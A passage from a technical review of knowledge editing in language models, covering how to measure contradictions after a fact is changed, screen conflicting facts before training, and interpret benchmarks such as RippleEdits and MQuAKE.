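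Hase and colleagues corrected factual errors in models using a second network trained to produce the weight changes. Agreement between paraphrases of the corrected facts rose from 61.4% to 94.5% on one dataset and from 24.7% to 84.6% on another. So an update can remove contradictions about the fact it targets, though implanting a falsehood might have a different effect. Accuracy on consequences also rose, from 58.3% to 75.5%, but this is harder to interpret because the model classified every main claim as false before the update, so consistency didn't require it to accept their consequences.

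To see how updating one answer affected others, Hase and colleagues built what they call a belief graph, which is different from the graph of rules described above. They updated one answer, recorded every other answer that changed, restored the model and repeated this for each statement. An arrow from one statement to another means that updating the first changed the answer to the second. With 10,444 statements from a fact-checking dataset, the graph had 1.88 million arrows, or about 180 changed answers per update. The researchers saw no reason why particular statements were connected. The most damaging 5% of updates each made at least 211 correct answers wrong.

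Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change after an update. On one question-answering dataset, about 25% of the wrong answers changed, mostly to other wrong answers, compared with about 4% of the right ones. Some contradictions will therefore appear and disappear in parts of the model's knowledge that were already unsettled.

### Baselines for newer models

Contradictions need to be measured before the update even in larger models. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its input gets longer. Every option in the paper's multiple-choice questions is correct, so a lack of ability cannot lower a model's score. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but size alone did not.

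Repeating a question is also a weaker check than it seems. Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 samples, then showed the model the same wrong answer from several invented AI agents and asked again. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. It fell less in their later tests on a curated set of 2,000 questions. Among those the same model had answered consistently, unanimous wrong agents lowered accuracy to between 62% and 81%, depending on the group of questions.

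They propose a score, Neighbour-Consistency Belief, to predict which answers will survive. For each target question they write about eight neighbouring questions on related facts, including attributes of the correct answer and things that must be true if it is correct. The model answers the target 30 times and each neighbour 10 times. The score is

$$S = \hat p_{*}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat p_i\right)^{1/m},$$

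where $\hat p_{*}$ is the share of correct answers to the target, $\hat p_i$ the share for neighbour $i$, and $m$ the number of neighbours. If the model always gets the target right and scores 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3 on four neighbours, $S$ is about 0.72. If it never gets the last neighbour right, $S$ is zero, however well it does on the others.

When Qwen3 was given one piece of misleading context from other agents, its accuracy fell by 17.6% on the highest-scoring 35% of questions and by 28.8% on the lowest-scoring 35%. The other three models showed similar gaps. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, because the high-scoring facts were also better known and easier.

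The fall to 33.8% measures how far a model gives way to pressure, not how many contradictions it holds when left alone. If an edited model abandons "Rome" when challenged, a tester can infer little about the edit without knowing how readily the original model abandoned "Paris" under the same challenge. The neighbour score also needs an answer key, and an implanted falsehood changes some of the right answers, so the tester has to decide first which old beliefs should survive.

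Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure something similar from a model's internal activations. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The belief about Oslo is then less secure, although a test of each claim alone would not reveal it. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

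$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of claims } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of claims } x},$$

where $x$ ranges over the other claims in the test that the model does not reject. A truth probe sorts the claims into true, false and neither. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers give the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and apply a probe to that. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the claims that the probe counts as believed. A stability of 0.88 means that the belief stays above the threshold under 88% of the other claims.

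In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. To test whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, then challenged the model on each one three times. The model's support for the less stable beliefs changed more in 30 of 36 model-subject combinations. The effects were small, with medians of one to three percentage points, and only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals lay entirely above zero.

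This is modest evidence that stability provides information beyond a belief's probability. The absolute values vary with the probe and the method of estimating $\Pr(P \mid x)$. The threshold also depends on the model, so an update could change a belief's stability just by moving the threshold. To compare stability before and after an update, a tester would need to use the same claims and threshold, and check that the probe still works on the updated model.

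### The before-and-after comparison

A sound comparison requires more than running a test before and after the update. Each of these steps rules out a different explanation for a contradiction that appears afterward.

1. **Use identical questions.** The tester writes them before seeing the updated model's answers and keeps the instructions, sampling settings and scoring the same. This rules out differences that come from the test.
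2. **Sample each answer repeatedly.** This rules out chance. If a model says "France" 80% of the time and "Italy" 20%, two single answers will differ 32% of the time even if nothing has changed. With the majority of 15 samples on each side, they will differ less than 1% of the time.
3. **Ask in several wordings.** This rules out a change confined to one phrase. The tester should decide beforehand how many wordings must agree before an answer counts as a claim the model holds.
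4. **Train a control model on the true version of the fact.** For the tower edit, it would get the same number of documents, in the same style, saying that the tower is in Paris. This rules out effects of heavy training on the subject. Contradictions that appear in this model too do not come from the false claim.
5. **Train another control on neutral text.** It gets the same amount of text and the same training settings, but the text is about something else. This rules out the general effects of further training.

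There is some evidence of general effects. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), more training data made small models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases. Tsujimura and colleagues' result on code and mathematics also shows that training can change consistency without teaching the model anything about the tested facts.

For a locate-then-edit method, the tester can create an equivalent of the true-version control by writing "Paris" into the model as though the fact were new, and of the neutral control by editing an unrelated subject. If the update corrects an error, the true version is the update itself, so the tester can instead train the control on a similar fact that the model already has right. Training varies from run to run, so the tester should ideally train each version several times. Hase and colleagues used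 five models per dataset for this reason.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester checks 500 pairs of claims and finds 40 contradictory pairs before the update and 65 afterwards. If the update resolved 10 of the original 40, then 30 of the 65 were there before and 35 are new.

| | Contradictory after | Consistent after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory before | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Consistent before | 35 | 425 | 460 |
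| Total | 65 | 435 | 500 |

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two yes-or-no measurements of the same items. It uses only the pairs that changed. If the update had no overall effect on consistency, a changed pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, so about 22 or 23 of the 45 should have become contradictory. With $b$ new contradictions and $c$ resolved ones, the statistic is

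$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(35-10)^2}{35+10} = \frac{625}{45} \approx 13.9.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 13.9 or more would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tests, so the rise is very unlikely to be noise.

The net change is 25 pairs, but this understates the harm because it subtracts the 10 repairs from the 35 new contradictions, and a user who meets a new contradiction gets no benefit from a repair elsewhere. If the update had resolved 35 contradictions and introduced 35 others, the net change and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, even though 35 previously consistent pairs would now conflict. A tester should therefore report the share of previously consistent pairs that became contradictory (here 35 of 460, or 7.6%) alongside the test.

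Some of the 35 new contradictions may have causes other than the false claim. Suppose the model trained on neutral text has 12 new contradictions and the model trained on the true version has 18. Then roughly 12 of the 35 come from further training and leftover noise, 6 from heavy training on the subject, and 17 from the falsehood. These estimated counts cannot be used to identify which 17 pairs the falsehood affected.

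McNemar's test also assumes that pairs are independent, but claim pairs often share a claim. If 20 of the new contradictions involve the Eiffel Tower's country, one changed answer may have produced all of them, and 13.9 would overstate the evidence. The tester can reduce this problem by testing many unrelated edits and treating each edit, with all its pairs, as a single unit when estimating uncertainty.

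## Screening new facts before they are trained in

A tester can catch some conflicts before an update by checking each new fact against what the model already states. Comparing the model before and after the update finds a contradiction only once the update has caused it. If the model already places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, the developers can drop an edit that places it in Rome, write tests for the edit's consequences, or choose a method that also removes the old fact. An ordinary content filter doesn't replace this check, because it screens for harmful text and can pass a harmful falsehood that is worded like any other fact.

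### Asking the model first

The cheapest check asks the model the question that the new fact answers. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions from a fine-tuning dataset. It flags a question $x$ if

$$P(\hat y \mid x) > T \quad \text{and} \quad \hat y \neq y_{\text{new}},$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's preferred answer, $y_{\text{new}}$ is the answer in the training data, and $T$ is a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 would trigger a flag on the Rome edit. The purpose here is to improve learning. Confident errors resist correction, so the researchers first train the model on extra text about the flagged facts.

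This rule finds only direct conflicts. Suppose the new fact is that the airport nearest the Eiffel Tower is Rome Fiumicino. A model that splits its probability between two Paris airports may give neither more than 0.8, so the rule does not flag the new fact, even though it contradicts the model's confident belief that the tower is in Paris. To catch this, the tester also has to ask about neighbouring facts.

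A model that fails the question may also have learned the fact already. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 30.0% of a set of facts correctly across the test prompts. After the researchers trained it on false versions of the facts, it gave the true answer to 7.1% of those it had previously failed. The researchers do not know why, but one possibility is that the model had already learned some of these facts and the first test missed them. A screen based on that test would have labelled them as new to the model.

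### Reading activations and gradients

One research team built a more elaborate screen for GPT-2, a classifier that sorts sentences into three classes. A sentence is familiar if it states something the model has already learned, conflicting if it contradicts something the model has learned, and novel if the model has learned nothing about its subject. The process has four steps.

1. **Forward pass.** The model reads the sentence, and the team records the outputs (activations) of four weight matrices in every layer, two in the attention module and two in the MLP.
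2. **Backward pass.** Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, works out how the model's prediction error on the sentence would change if each of those outputs changed. In training, these gradients would determine how to adjust the weights. Here the team only records them.
3. **Summary.** The team reduces the recorded values to statistics for each layer, such as their mean. Each sentence ends up as 240 numbers.
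4. **Classification.** A standard classifier learns to predict the class from those numbers. The team tried a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the classes.

Gradients are close to zero when a model already predicts a sentence well, and large when it predicts the sentence poorly. But both novel and conflicting sentences can produce large gradients. Activations may help to separate the two by reflecting whether the subject is familiar to the model.

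The team tested GPT-2 as released and after fine-tuning it on the facts that would count as familiar. They used 1,000 sentences per class, except that the pretrained model had only 600 familiar ones. The support vector machine was 94.7% accurate on the pretrained model and 99.5% accurate on the fine-tuned one. The random forest scored 92.8% and 98.8%. Always guessing the largest class would have scored 38% and 33%.

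Access to the model's internals turned out to be unnecessary. The team also trained classifiers on output probabilities alone:

| Information given to the classifier | Pretrained GPT-2 | Fine-tuned GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients (240 numbers) | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Probabilities of the last three tokens and of the whole statement (4 numbers) | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| These four, plus the model's top 100 predictions and the spread of its probabilities (1,204 numbers) | 98.3% | 97.8% |

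On the pretrained model, which is closer to what a developer would have, the full set of output probabilities did better than activations and gradients. The screen therefore needs no backward pass, so it takes less compute.

These accuracies probably overstate how well the screen would work in practice. The conflicting sentences came from CounterFact, but the team had GPT-3.5 write the novel ones by replacing real subjects with imaginary ones. A sentence about Toko Yasuda playing the guitar became one about "Zara Zorin" and the theremin, and the Autonomous University of Madrid became the "Floating Academia of Zephyria". A classifier could learn to recognise fantasy names without detecting what the model knows. Real new facts, such as who becomes a country's next prime minister, are usually about existing people and places.

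An accuracy of 94.7% on the pretrained model means about 138 errors in 2,600 sentences. If invented names made the 1,000 novel sentences so easy that none were misclassified, all the errors were among the 1,600 familiar and conflicting sentences. Accuracy on the distinction a tester cares about, familiar versus conflicting, would then be about 91%, which is still good.

When conflicts are rare, most of the updates a classifier flags can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed updates conflict with the model's knowledge, and the classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would raise 95 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so someone would have to check about six flags to find each real conflict.

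The sentences are also short and follow simple templates, and each conflicting one gives the wrong object for a known subject and relation. The airport example, where the conflict is with a different fact, would be a much harder test. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a classifier trained on its activations would need retraining for any other model. The results show that the signal exists in a small model, but we can't tell from them how accurate the screen would be on a current one.

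### How much damage a conflicting fact does

The same team argued that screening matters because conflicting facts do "catastrophic" damage to unrelated knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new facts that did not conflict with them. Accuracy on the original 2,000 fell to about 93%. Next they trained the model on statements contradicting the 1,000 new facts and retested it on the original 2,000, none of which had been contradicted.

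| Last update, with ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy on the 2,000 old facts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 non-conflicting facts | about 93% |
| 10 conflicting facts | 10.7% |
| 100 conflicting facts | 23.8% |
| 1,000 conflicting facts | 18.2% |

The team also tried updating only "plastic" neurons, meaning those that earlier training had used little. When the new facts did not conflict with the old ones, this kept accuracy on the old facts above 98%. With ten conflicting facts and 8,000 plastic neurons, the model kept 90.9% of the old facts but learned only 2% of the new ones. With 20,000 neurons, it learned 75.2% of the new facts and kept 73.5% of the old ones. The larger models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also lost old facts after conflicting updates.

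Conflict may not explain the whole gap between 93% and 18%. The 93% was measured after the second round of training, whereas the conflicting facts were added in a third. The fairest control would be a third round of non-conflicting facts. The runs with ten facts are even harder to interpret, because the 93% comes from an update a hundred times larger. Ten conflicting facts also did more harm than 1,000, which suggests that something other than the amount of contradiction contributed to the harm, perhaps overfitting to a tiny training set.

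The old facts may also have been easier to lose than facts repeated throughout pretraining, because the model had learned them in a short round of fine-tuning. The team acknowledges that 2,000 facts are a small part of the facts a larger model has learned, so tracking them reveals little about the rest.

Knowledge-editing results suggest that conflict alone need not cause a collapse. The edits in CounterFact are designed to conflict with the model's knowledge. Jung and colleagues report that when MEMIT made 10,000 such edits to GPT-J, 98.9% succeeded and locality fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. This is a serious loss, but much smaller than the one in the table. The comparison is imperfect because locality in this test only requires the right answer to remain more probable than the edit's new object. When the classifier team tried to add ten conflicting facts to their own fine-tuned GPT-2 with MEMIT,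 the model kept 96.2% of the old facts but learned none of the new ones.

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts that don't conflict with the new ones. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. The model had 43 identifiers right beforehand and began getting 24 of them wrong during training. Neither the popularity of a term in the pretraining text nor the model's latent knowledge of it predicted which ones it would lose. The sample is small, but the result suggests that such losses may be hard to predict from measurements taken before training.

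Similarity between facts may be a better guide than contradiction to which new facts will damage old ones. If new facts displaced old ones because the model was running out of room, the losses should be widespread and grow with the number of facts stored, whereas interference between similar facts should concentrate the losses on similar subjects. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tests these explanations in synthetic data and concludes that semantic overlap drives the interference. This could account for some of the damage in the GPT-2 experiments, because CounterFact reuses a limited set of relations, so an "unrelated" fact may involve the same relation as the new one, such as a different person's mother tongue.

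The evidence supports the word "catastrophic" only when ordinary fine-tuning reverses facts that a fairly small model has recently memorised, and the finding may not extend to other models or methods. A conflict flag is a reason to run more locality tests, especially on similar facts, but an unflagged fact isn't necessarily safe.

### Looking the fact up in a knowledge graph

Another approach is to keep a record of facts outside the model and check new facts against it. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a knowledge graph, a database of fact triples. A small language model turns a user's request into a triple, a controller checks the triple against the graph, and an editor changes both the graph and the main model.

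Suppose a user writes, "Change the location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome." The request becomes (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome), and the controller searches the graph for the same subject and relation.

- If the graph already contains this triple, the controller does nothing.
- If the graph has no location for the tower, the controller adds the triple and sends it to the editor.
- If the graph gives a different location, such as Paris, the controller deletes that triple, undoes any edit that put it in the model, and then makes the new edit.

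The controller also checks whether the relation has a reverse. If it does, the system stores and edits the reversed triple too, for example (Rome, location of, Eiffel Tower). It then finds nearby triples in the graph and applies logical rules to them. From "Rome is in Italy" it could derive that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy, and add this to the edit. Zhang and colleagues want to prevent a model from learning that Joe Biden has replaced Donald Trump as president while still naming Melania Trump as First Lady.

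The system undoes an edit by subtracting the weight change it saved when it made the edit. If a second user later changes the tower's location to Lyon, the system can remove the Rome edit first. But the model learned the Paris location in pretraining, so there is no saved change to subtract. The controller can delete Paris from the graph, but the fact may remain in the model's weights.

The whole check depends on the graph matching the model's weights, which Zhang and colleagues assume. When the two disagree, the controller makes mistakes that it has no way to notice:

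| Location in the graph | Location the model holds | Response to the Rome request | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Adds Rome and edits the model | Nobody learns that there was a conflict |
| Rome | Paris | Does nothing | The model still says Paris |
| Paris | Lyon | Deletes Paris and edits the model | The check finds a conflict with a belief the model doesn't hold |

The case in the second row could easily happen. When the system used MEMIT to edit facts about American politicians in Qwen2-7B, about 4.5% of single edits failed. The graph would still record those edits as done, so repeating the request would have no effect.

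The rule for finding conflicts is also too strict for some relations. It treats any second object as a conflict, so adding Barack Obama's daughter Sasha to a graph that lists Malia as his child would delete the entry for Malia. A better controller would need to apply the rule only to relations that allow a single object.

For the same politicians, the full system raised accuracy on questions one step away from the edited fact to 76.3%, from 40.2% with MEMIT alone. However, the system writes many of the edit's consequences into the model directly, so the higher score doesn't show that the model worked them out. The graphs were also small, starting from about 500 entities that the researchers had checked carefully. Zhang and colleagues report that performance falls when the graph lacks the relevant facts or the first step extracts the wrong triple.

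### Conflicts between edits

Two updates that each look harmless can contradict each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, built a dataset of such pairs from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. In their main example, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. Even if both edits succeed on their own prompts, the model may still complete "Jacques is the husband of" with "Marie". Its answers then give Marie's husband as Jacques and Jacques's wife as Maurice, which cannot both be true if each person has one spouse.

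Suppose one user changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and another user then names someone else as Jacques's wife. This conflict is called a reverse edit. A check that only compares edits with the same subject and relation would miss it, because the first edit is about Marie's husband and the second is about Jacques's wife. OneEdit would catch it, because it would have stored "Jacques's wife is Marie" along with the first edit. But undoing the first edit could also restore Pierre as Marie's husband, which neither user asked for.

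A composite edit creates a conflict through a third fact that stays the same. For example, the first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. The unchanged fact is that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's. After both edits, Li and colleagues expect the model to output German as the language of *Hamlet*.

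They measure conflict in two main ways. The conflict score is the percentage of cases in which the fact from the second edit is more probable than the outdated one from the first. The explicit version uses the second edit's own wording ("Jacques's wife is"), and the implicit version approaches the fact from the other side ("Maurice's husband is"). The conflict magnitude is the share of the outdated fact's probability that the second edit removes:

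$$\text{CM} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1},$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the outdated fact after the first edit and $p_2$ its probability after the second. If "Marie's husband is Jacques" falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the second edit has removed 75% of it. For composite edits, they also measure how much probability the third fact loses. The table gives results for GPT-J, in percentages. MEND is a method that uses a second network to turn fine-tuning gradients into an edit.

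| Method | Reverse: explicit score | Reverse: implicit score | Reverse: outdated fact removed | Composite: implicit score | Composite: outdated fact removed | Composite: third fact lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.6 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| MEND | 88.9 | 6.4 | 60.7 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 56.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 29.2 | 39.3 | 81.0 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 49.3 | 28.8 | 64.5 |

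With ROME and MEMIT, the second reverse edit removed essentially none of the outdated fact. Both methods store facts under the subject's key, so an edit to Jacques does not change what is stored under Marie. But when both edits changed the same subject and relation, ROME's second edit removed 94% of the first edit's answer.

Fine-tuning removed 97% of the outdated fact but had an implicit score of only 4.2%. The model mostly stopped giving Jacques as Marie's husband, but it did not learn that he was Maurice's. In the composite case, fine-tuning scored well on conflict but reduced the third fact's probability by 90%. Forgetting that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is a poor way to remove a contradiction about the play's language, because the model loses a true fact.

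Some of the dataset's rules are questionable. A person can write in two languages, so listing Shakespeare's language as German and *Hamlet*'s as French is not a contradiction. Another rule infers that a mother's spouse is her child's father, which may be wrong. A model that failed to apply these rules would not always be inconsistent. The reverse edits are better evidence, because "husband of" and "wife of" describe the same marriage.

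Developers should check updates against each other before training on any of them. Li and colleagues suggest doing this with logical rules from knowledge graphs. Comparing two lists of triples is far easier than comparing a triple with a model's weights, and it needs no access to the model. It can also reveal that one of the edits is a mistake, which no editing method could detect on its own.

### Why undoing a bad edit is not enough

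Screening would matter less if developers could reverse any bad update with another edit. Li and colleagues tested whether they can by changing a fact to something false and then changing it back, using relations with several right answers. For example, the Israeli writer Uri Avnery received the Sokolov Award, the Right Livelihood Award and at least three others. The first edit gave him the title Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic, and the second restored the Sokolov Award.

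The researchers then checked whether the other correct awards had become less probable than in the original model. They call this damage knowledge distortion. In GPT-J, when the false answer was unlike the true ones, 79.0% of the other correct answers lost probability with ROME and 72.0% with MEMIT. When the false answer was similar to the true ones, the figures were 67.4% and 56.9%.

The measure counts even a tiny fall in probability, and some fall is likely whenever an edit makes one answer much more probable, because the probabilities must add up to one. But the model had clearly not returned to its original state. Writing in several correct answers at once reduced the first MEMIT figure from 72.0% to 3.8%, though the success rate of the edits also fell, from 99.7% to 80.3%. Restoring a saved copy of the original weights is a more reliable way to undo an update.

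### Removing the fact being replaced

If screening finds a conflict, the developer may still want to make the update, perhaps with a method such as CoME, which subtracts the old fact while writing the new one.

To move the tower from Paris to Rome, an ordinary edit finds a vector $\delta$ that makes the model answer "Rome". CoME also finds a vector $\delta'$ that would make it answer "Paris". Subtracting all of $\delta'$ could damage the model's ability to understand the prompt, because both vectors help the model produce an answer to the same question. The method therefore estimates the part they share, $\delta''$, by projecting $\delta'$ onto the direction halfway between the two. It then changes the target state $z$ to

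$$z' = z - \alpha(\delta' - \delta''),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the removal. By default it is 0.1, and the method applies the change only to the 20% of entries where it is largest.

Here is a two-dimensional example without that last restriction. Let $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $\delta' = (0, 1)$. The shared part is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$ as the part specific to Paris. Subtracting a tenth of that part from $\delta$ gives an edit of $(1.05, -0.05)$, which pushes slightly harder towards Rome and slightly away from Paris.

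CoME's gains are modest. With 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, adding CoME to MEMIT raised success on paraphrases from 88.6% to 91.1% and lowered locality from 73.7% to 73.2%. On Llama 3 with zsRE, it slightly reduced success on both the edited prompts and their paraphrases. Stronger removal made the edits more effective but did more damage to other facts. Without the 20% limit, locality on GPT-J fell to 68.9%.

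*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tests more directly whether the old answer has gone, by measuring the percentage of paraphrased questions to which an updated model still gives it. The researchers tested a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model after a single update:

| Method | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.8% | 6.8% |
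| MEMIT | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| F-Learning, which forgets the old fact before learning the new one | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| CoRSA, the paper's own method | 1.3% | 2.2% |

CoRSA left far fewer outdated answers than the others. But the test covers only paraphrases of the edited fact, not its consequences.

Removal can also go too far, because older information can remain true of the past. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in CoME. All these methods must also be given the old answer to remove. That answer is obvious for an edit like the tower's, but hard to find when a new fact conflicts only indirectly with what the model has learned.

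## Testing the facts that should change and the facts that should not

A tester can check how far an update reached by writing a set of questions for each edit. Consequence tests cover the facts that should change, and locality tests cover those that should not.

### From one edit to a set of questions

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the best-known collection of such questions. It contains about 5,000 edits, each with questions that test up to six criteria. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the medieval English politician Nicholas Carminowe. The questions below illustrate the six criteria for that edit.

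| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince (new) |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Politician (new) |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe (new) |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe (new) |
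| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson a sibling of Prince? | Yes (unchanged) |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw (unchanged) |

A tester can generate all of these from a knowledge graph. Logical generalisation needs a rule about the relation, in this case that if one person is a sibling of another, the reverse is also true. Compositionality I combines the edited fact with a fact about the new object, Carminowe. Compositionality II starts from a fact that leads to the subject, so Prince's name doesn't appear in the question. Aliases come from the graph's list of alternative names. Preservation uses the other objects of the same relation, and relation specificity uses other relations of the same subject. For relation specificity, the tester has to choose relations that the edit doesn't affect. "How many siblings did Prince have?" would be unsuitable because the edit changes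 the answer, even though the question is about a different relation.

The Prince example also shows how an answer key can be wrong. Prince had several siblings, and his sister Tyka was a singer, so a model that answers "singer" when asked for his sibling's profession is still correct. A worse problem is that, if siblings share a mother, the edit makes Carminowe a son of Mattie Shaw, who lived in the twentieth century, and this conflicts with his dates. A model that inferred this relationship and retained his dates would contradict itself because it had followed the edit faithfully.

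MQuAKE, a dataset that Zhong, Wu and colleagues published in 2023, has longer chains of two to four steps. The edit changes at least one step. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" changes from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. Each question is phrased three ways, and the model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. This scoring is lenient as a measure of reasoning, and it can miss contradictions because a model can pass with one right answer and two outdated ones.

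### What edited models get right

The first results were poor. Cohen and colleagues found that the editing methods of 2023 passed no more than about two-thirds of the RippleEdits tests on average, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. On MQuAKE, after editing with ROME or MEMIT, GPT-J recalled over 90% of the edited facts but answered fewer than 10% of the multi-step questions.

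By 2026, composition was still the weak point. Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits about well-known people and things from RippleEdits, choosing them so that both kinds of composition had enough questions. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Model and method | Edited fact | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliases | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96 | 22 | 0 | 53 | 27 |
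| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 55 | 24 | 0 | 22 | 38 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 73 | 53 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MEMIT | 98 | 18 | 3 | 79 | 41 |

The near-zero scores on Compositionality II make sense because these methods store facts under the subject's key. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince, so the model may identify him only in layers after those that hold the edit. Stating the fact in the prompt no longer looked better than editing the weights. IKE, which does this with worked examples, scored 93% on the edited fact in LLaMA2-7B but 6% and 0% on composition.

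Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both sides of the problem in GPT-J. They took edits from RippleEdits and built their own sets of related facts, using logical rules to find the ones that should change. They then changed only the target fact and measured

$$\text{propagation} = \frac{\text{dependent facts with the new right answer}}{\text{all dependent facts}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{\text{facts right before and wrong after}}{\text{all facts that should stay}}.$$

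Averaged over five methods, propagation was 62.5% and loss was 64.7%. AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect old knowledge, had the highest loss, at 71.2%. The true loss is probably higher, because the denominator includes facts that GPT-J never knew. If the model had 80% of the tested facts right before the edit, the average loss of 64.7% would mean it lost about 81% of the facts it knew.

Faulty questions explain little of this. An audit of 200 RippleEdits edits found that 95.1% of the dependent facts and 96.8% of the facts that should not change were classified correctly. Edits carry over to dependent facts much more often here than in Cao and colleagues' composition tests, but many of the questions are of different kinds, so the gap does not show that one set of methods or models is better.

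In a larger experiment, Huang and colleagues made 839 edits in batches of ten to each of three models. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit was correct on 99.2% of the edited facts, 60.5% of the logical generalisations, 62.6% of the aliases and 55.7% of the relation-specificity questions. Their own method, which plans the changes to a fact and its neighbours together, scored 96.2%, 72.1%, 73.3% and 72.4% on the same measures, in the same order. Every method also received the neighbouring facts to edit, so a high score does not show that the model inferred the consequences. The low scores are more informative, since the methods fell short even with the consequences supplied.

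### Scores that cover different edits

A consequence score depends on which edits it includes. The RippleEdits protocol first checks whether the model gives the new answer, then scores the consequences of only the edits that pass this check. If two methods succeed on different edits, their scores are based on different sets of questions.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) shows how misleading the comparison can be. Most language models write from left to right, but masked diffusion models start with a blank answer and fill it in over several passes. MEMIT, adapted to these models, optimises an edit for a fully blank answer. When the answer has several tokens, the edit often fails after the model has filled in the first one. Park and Jo corrected this by also optimising the edit for partly filled answers, then compared the original and corrected versions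 on 100 single edits from RippleEdits.

| Model | Version | Edits verified | Logical generalisation, all verified edits | Logical generalisation, edits verified under both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Uncorrected | 18 | 33% | 33% |
| LLaDA | Corrected | 58 | 14% | 33% |
| Dream | Uncorrected | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Dream | Corrected | 70 | 22% | 50% |

The versions with and without the correction score identically on the edits that both got into the model. The corrected version's average score is lower by half or more because it also succeeds on many harder edits.

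A hypothetical example can reproduce the pattern. If the uncorrected version verifies 20 easy edits and passes the consequence test for 10 of them, it scores 50%. The corrected version might get the same results on those 20 edits, but also verify 50 harder ones and pass the test for 5 of them. Its score would then be 15 out of 70, or 21%, even though it did at least as well on every edit.

Comparing only the shared edits removes this bias but can leave very little data. Park and Jo's last column is based on nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, because only some edits have logical-generalisation questions. If 33% means three successes in nine, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 65%. The results show no sign that the correction harms logical generalisation, but a moderate harm could easily go undetected with so few edits.

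Scoring every requested edit, as Huang and colleagues do, also avoids the selection. But it mixes edits the model never adopted with edits it adopted without updating their consequences, and only the second kind can produce a contradiction. In the arithmetic example, the corrected version passes more tests, but 55 of its successful edits have a failed consequence, compared with 10 before. A tester looking for contradictions should report the number of verified edits, how many of them fail a consequence test, and the comparison on shared edits.

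### When a failed test is a contradiction

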